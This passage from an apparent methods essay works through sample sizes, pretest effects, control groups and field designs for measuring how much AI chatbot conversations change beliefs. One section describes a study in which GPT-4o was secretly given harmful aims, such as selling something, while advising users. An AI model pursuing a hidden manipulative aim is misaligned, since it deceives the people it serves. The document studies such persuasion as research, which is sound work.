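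An ordinary experiment, in which everyone writes out their evidence, would find an effect of 13 points. The full table shows that 10 of those points would appear without the writing task and that the other 3 depend on both the task and the conversation. The 2.5-point average overstates the effect of writing alone, since belief fell by only 1 point among people who wrote out their evidence and then chatted about firefighters.

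The interaction could also be negative. If the people who elaborated and had the persuasive chat had ended at 72, the conversation effect would be 7 points with elaboration and 10 without it, meaning that writing out their case had made them harder to persuade.

### The number of people needed

Let σ be the standard deviation of the final ratings and N the total number of people, split equally among the four groups in the table. To estimate the average conversation effect, researchers compare one half of the sample with the other. To estimate the interaction, they add and subtract four averages, each from a quarter of the sample.

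variance of a main effect = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

variance of an interaction = 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference d has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). The required numbers are therefore

main effect: N = 2.8² × 4σ²/d²

interaction: N = 2.8² × 16σ²/d²

| True difference, with σ = 25 | People needed for a main effect | People needed for an interaction |
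|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 140 | 550 |
| 6 points | 550 | 2,200 |
| 3 points | 2,200 | 8,700 |
| 1.5 points | 8,700 | 35,000 |

An experiment with 140 people can detect a 12-point conversation effect, but it takes 8,700 people to detect that the elaboration task accounts for a quarter of that effect. This is probably one reason why researchers have known since 2024 whether the conversation has an effect, but still don't know whether the elaboration task contributes to it.

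The assumed standard deviation of 25 points is close to the 24.6 that Costello and colleagues found after the persuasive chat. Ratings in the control group probably vary less, because few people in it change their minds. If the control group's standard deviation were 16, about 6,100 people would be enough.

Adding the other two steps doesn't increase the number of people needed to test any one pair. Because the researchers randomise every step independently, they can use the same 8,700 people to test whether the conversation's effect depends on elaboration, on the first rating or on the delay. Testing a combination of three steps takes many more people, because the estimate adds and subtracts eight group averages and so has a variance of 64σ²/N. Detecting a 3-point difference in how much elaboration strengthens the conversation's effect with and without a first rating would take about 35,000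 people.

Delaying the measurement also makes the interaction harder to detect. If only 39% of every effect remains after a month, as in one of the policy follow-ups, the 3-point interaction shrinks to about 1.2 points, and detecting it would take about 55,000 people in the one-month groups alone. Fading itself is much easier to detect. If the conversation effect falls from 12 points to 5, the difference between the immediate and delayed groups is 7 points, which takes about 1,600 people to detect.

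Running 8,700 sessions of 20 minutes would cost about $46,000, which is not prohibitive. This estimate uses the rate given in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* (Diaz and Rossiter, 2025), about $1,333 for a five-minute survey of 1,000 people on Prolific. Finding the participants may be harder. Judging by the share of entrants who reached the final analysis in the 2026 experiments, researchers would have to start with 20,000 to 27,000 people to end up with 8,700 who believe a conspiracy theory.

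### How a first rating improves precision

Adjusting for a first rating multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is again the correlation between the two ratings within a group. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) reports an average correlation of 0.5 for single questions in a study of attitudes to abortion, and 0.9 for an index of several questions.

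If everyone gave a first rating, detecting the 3-point interaction with elaboration would take about 6,500 people if the correlation between first and final ratings were 0.5, and about 1,700 if it were 0.9. In the conspiracy experiments the correlation was roughly 0.56, which would require about 6,000 people. Researchers could raise the correlation, and save a lot of money by recruiting fewer people, if they replaced the single slider with several questions about the same theory, such as whether the gunman acted alone and whether officials hid what they knew.

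Only half of the groups in the factorial experiment have a first rating. Researchers can estimate the interaction separately in the groups with and without first ratings, and give the more precise estimate more weight. With a correlation of 0.56, they would need about 7,100 people.

A first rating helps less in measuring its own effect. To measure pretest sensitisation, researchers compare the conversation effect among people with a first rating and people without one, and the rating improves precision only among those who gave it. The variance is

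8σ²(2 − r²)/N

If the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.56, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 7,400 people. Even if the first rating predicted the second perfectly, it would still take about 4,400. When the correlation is high, researchers can gain slightly more precision by assigning more than half of the sample to the groups without a first rating, because those groups' averages are noisier.

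### Choosing believers without asking them on the day

If researchers drop the first rating and admit everyone, sceptics dilute the effects. When half of the participants already reject the theory and so have no belief to lower, a 3-point interaction among believers shrinks to an average of 1.5 points across the sample, and the required sample size rises to 35,000.

A better option is to ask about the theory a few days before the conversation, among many other questions. A participant might rate forty statements about history, health and politics on Monday and receive an invitation to try a chatbot the following week. She has less reason to connect the two and is less likely to remember that she rated the Kennedy plot 80. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, also recommends collecting baseline measures some time before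 the treatment.

Broockman and colleagues made the treatment look unrelated to the survey. They recruited registered voters by post for an online survey, and canvassers later visited the respondents' homes. Some canvassers talked about abortion and others about recycling, so the researchers could compare the people who opened the door in each group. They then invited respondents to another survey. In a chatbot experiment, this design would weaken demand effects as well as pretest effects, because participants can't easily give the hoped-for answer if they don't know that the chat and the questionnaire are connected. The researchers would have to delay the debrief until after the last rating, which is easier to justify if the chatbot argues truthfully than if it promotes a conspiracy theory.

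Asking the outcome questions before the treatment could backfire if the extra survey makes people drop out. Diaz and Rossiter tested this by repeating three published experiments and randomly assigning people to different designs. One experiment had three surveys over a week to a week and a half, with the treatment in the second. Adding 12 questions to the first survey, including the outcome questions, left dropout almost unchanged (14.2% compared with 13.0%). The earlier answers correlated at 0.69 with the later ones, and using them made the standard error about 25% smaller. With almost half as many people, the design with earlier answers would have been about as precise as the one without.

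Asking an earlier question that only resembles the outcome question may not improve precision. In another of the three experiments, the answers to two such questions had a correlation of 0.28, and the standard error was about 15% larger. Diaz and Rossiter attribute the increase to chance in a small sample, but even in theory such a weak correlation would reduce the standard error by only about 4%.

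Their experiments compared precision and dropout, so they don't show whether asking a question a week earlier distorts the treatment effect less than asking it minutes earlier. Jordan and colleagues found that moving the questions further apart within one short survey didn't help. A week should allow more forgetting, but researchers still need to test that.

With this remedy, everyone has already rated the theory in an earlier survey, so the first-rating step now compares people who rate it again just before the chat with people who don't. Some people's belief will have fallen below 50 by then, and researchers must keep them in every group. Excluding only those whose new rating revealed the drop would make the groups no longer comparable. To check whether the earlier survey had any effect, researchers could recruit another group with a general question about conspiracies that doesn't mention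 the theory.

### Giving the AI something to answer

Skipping the elaboration task also deprives the model of the participant's reasons, so a weaker effect wouldn't show that she had become less receptive.

One remedy is to have the chatbot ask participants what they believe and why at the start of the conversation, after any first rating. This resembles ordinary use, in which people usually explain their views to the chatbot itself. But participants still write out their reasons, so this design makes the writing part of the conversation without showing how much of the change in belief comes from the writing.

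Researchers could separate the effect of writing from the effect of what the model knows by comparing three groups, each with its own suitable control group. In the first, participants write nothing about their evidence, and the model receives only the theory. In the second, they write out their evidence for the theory, but the model doesn't receive it. In the third, they write it out and the model receives it. If the conversation effects were 9, 10 and 13 points respectively, writing would have made people 1 point more receptive, and receiving their evidence would have made the model 3 points more persuasive.

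In a full conversation, people would soon type their reasons anyway, which would make the groups more alike. Researchers should therefore use a single message from the model, which produced most of the full conversation's effect in the second 2026 experiment. People who have written a paragraph about the gunshots may be annoyed when the reply doesn't address it, and this would make the writing look less helpful than it is. Telling them beforehand that the AI won't read their answer should reduce the annoyance.

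Hackenburg and colleagues randomised what the model knew about the participant. But everyone in their policy experiments first explained their attitude in writing, so the experiments can't show how the writing affected the participants.

If participants don't write anything, the AI also has nothing to turn into a focal statement. Researchers can instead let them choose a fixed statement from a list in the earlier survey. This statement is the same for everyone who chooses it and can't include a participant's own evidence, but it may not match her version of the theory.

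Fixed statements can also improve precision in the groups without a first rating. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had people rate various statements before talking with a chatbot, and the choice of statement accounted for 23% of the variation in those ratings. If it accounted for as much of the variation in ratings after the chat, adjusting for it would reduce the required sample from 8,700 to about 6,700. The reduction would be smaller among believers, who rate all their chosen theories highly.

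### What the control group should do

In a factorial experiment, control participants do the same writing or rating tasks as the treated participants in the matching group. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the arguments with the effect of the tasks.

The control activity also affects what the comparison measures. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), people talked with a chatbot about immigration or the minimum wage for up to 500 seconds, while controls watched an unrelated video or, in some cases, looked at a blank page. The difference between the groups includes the effect of everything that happened during the conversation, including the participants' own thinking and typing. The comparison group in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) did a demanding writing task without AI. Its members averaged 6.41 on a nine-point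 scale of mental effort, compared with 7.02 for people who talked with the AI. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes any effect of effortful writing that both groups share.

Suppose writing about the minimum wage for eight minutes shifts attitudes by 2 points, and writing with a chatbot that argues back shifts them by 12. The estimated effect of the conversation would be 12 points compared with a control group that does neither, and 10 points compared with a group that writes alone. The 12-point estimate is right for someone who would otherwise have thought about something else, and the 10-point estimate is right for someone who would have worked through the issue alone.

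Events can change later ratings even when the control group does a matched task. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) studied 5,432 American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. The treated group received AI-written rebuttals of election rumours, as an article or through a chatbot, before reading the rumours. Controls received AI-written material on neutral election topics in the same formats. The week after the election, 4,385 of the participants answered a second survey. Belief in the rumours was still lower in the treated group, but the initial gain in confidence in the election had not fully lasted.

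The gain may have faded, or it may have lasted but been hidden by the election result. Linegar and colleagues think the second is possible because voters tend to trust an election more after their side wins. When everyone starts at about the same time, researchers can't separate the effect of the delay's length from the effect of events during it. They could instead randomly assign people start dates over several months, so that some give an immediate rating in the same week as others give a delayed one.

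### When nobody has asked about the belief

People ordinarily ask a chatbot for advice without first rating their beliefs. If a survey asks someone how beneficial high-risk investments are before she asks a chatbot whether to start investing, she may bring up risk when she otherwise wouldn't have. The first rating would then change the conversation as well as her later survey answers.

Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this situation. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, rate a related statement from 0 to 100, and talk with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The model had a hidden aim for most participants, either harmful (such as selling something) or beneficial, and no hidden aim for the rest. Everyone then rated the statement again.

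Ratings moved by about 15.8 points on average, ignoring direction. Because upward and downward movements don't cancel out in this figure, random variation in people's answers increases it. If the random error in each answer has a standard deviation of 10 points, a person's two answers will differ by about 11 points on average even when nobody's belief has changed. The published effect size (0.148) and standard deviation (22.4) imply that ratings moved by about 3.3 points on average once opposite movements cancel.

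Shen and colleagues randomly assigned whether the model had a harmful aim, and report that the odds of moving toward the harmful belief were about twice as high when it did. This comparison measures the effect of the hidden aim. But everyone talked with the AI, so the experiment can't measure how much consulting a chatbot changes beliefs compared with not using one. Everyone also gave a first rating, and nobody answered again later.

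One way to avoid questionnaires would be to estimate belief change from the conversation itself. Shen and colleagues tested this by giving language models each transcript, the statement and the person's first rating. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the actual change at 0.46, but its typical error was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the same average change for everyone. Some of the correlation may come from the first rating, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise. In ordinary use, the model wouldn't have that rating.

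Another approach is to look for persuasion in what the chatbot writes. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five language models in 6,000 simulated conversations in which an AI played the user. The questions came from Reddit forums on mental health, politics, marketing and simple explanations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, then labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. The researchers compared which techniques appeared in ordinary conversations and in explicitly persuasive ones.

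Of 7,657 replies written without an instruction to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one persuasion technique. The most common, found in 69% of replies, was a logical appeal, which can be as ordinary as giving a reason for advice. Poungpeth and colleagues accept that a reply can use a technique without persuading anyone, and their study had no human users whose beliefs they could measure. Because nearly every reply contained a technique, the presence of one can't predict which conversations change minds. In Shen and colleagues' conversations with human users, most automated ratings of manipulation were almost unrelated to the size of the belief shift. The strongest correlation, 0.14, was for a general rating of persuasiveness.

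The audit is more useful for showing how laboratory conversations differ from ordinary ones. When the researchers told the models to persuade, the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%, and selective framing became more common. An effect measured with a model told to persuade may therefore not apply when the same model gives advice.

### Randomising access and the time of the question

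To measure the effect of ordinary use, researchers can randomise who uses a chatbot without telling it to persuade anyone. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes a British experiment in which people researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Search is a sensible comparison because many people would use it if they had no chatbot. Unlike in ordinary use, though, participants rated their beliefs beforehand and were told to research the topics. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave some students access to AI while they wrote an essay, then tested everyone without it, both immediately and a week later. They measured learning, but researchers could measure beliefs the same way.

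A longer field experiment could give randomly chosen people a free AI subscription and survey everyone months later. Most of them would never discuss the belief being studied. If the offer leads a share A of people to have a relevant conversation they wouldn't otherwise have had, the offer's average effect is A times the effect of a conversation, and the required sample grows by a factor of 1/A². With a 12-point effect and A = 0.1, the required sample rises from 140 people to about 14,000.

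Broockman and colleagues' recycling conversation suggests a design that needs fewer participants. Researchers could wait until a consenting user raises the topic, and only then randomise how the chatbot responds, for example whether it volunteers counterevidence or just answers the question. Everyone in the comparison would have had a relevant conversation. If one user in ten raised the topic, researchers would need to enrol only about 1,400 people and survey 140 of them. This would measure the effect of the chatbot's approach, but not the effect of having a chatbot.

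Researchers could also ask each person about the belief only once, at a randomly assigned time. Some users would answer just after raising the topic, before the chatbot replies, and others after the conversation or a month later. Asking before the reply may well alter the rest of that person's conversation, but this doesn't affect the measurement, because the researchers use only the answer she has already given. The difference between the early and late answers estimates how much belief changes over the conversation, including any effect of what users write after their opening message. News and other conversations will also have affected the answers given a month later, so that comparison also needs people randomly assigned to receive a different response from the chatbot.

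Researchers can sometimes observe a decision instead of asking about beliefs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used real petition signatures as an outcome, which researchers can compare between randomly assigned groups without first asking people what they think. However, a signature records only one decision, and someone may become much less sure of her view but still not sign.
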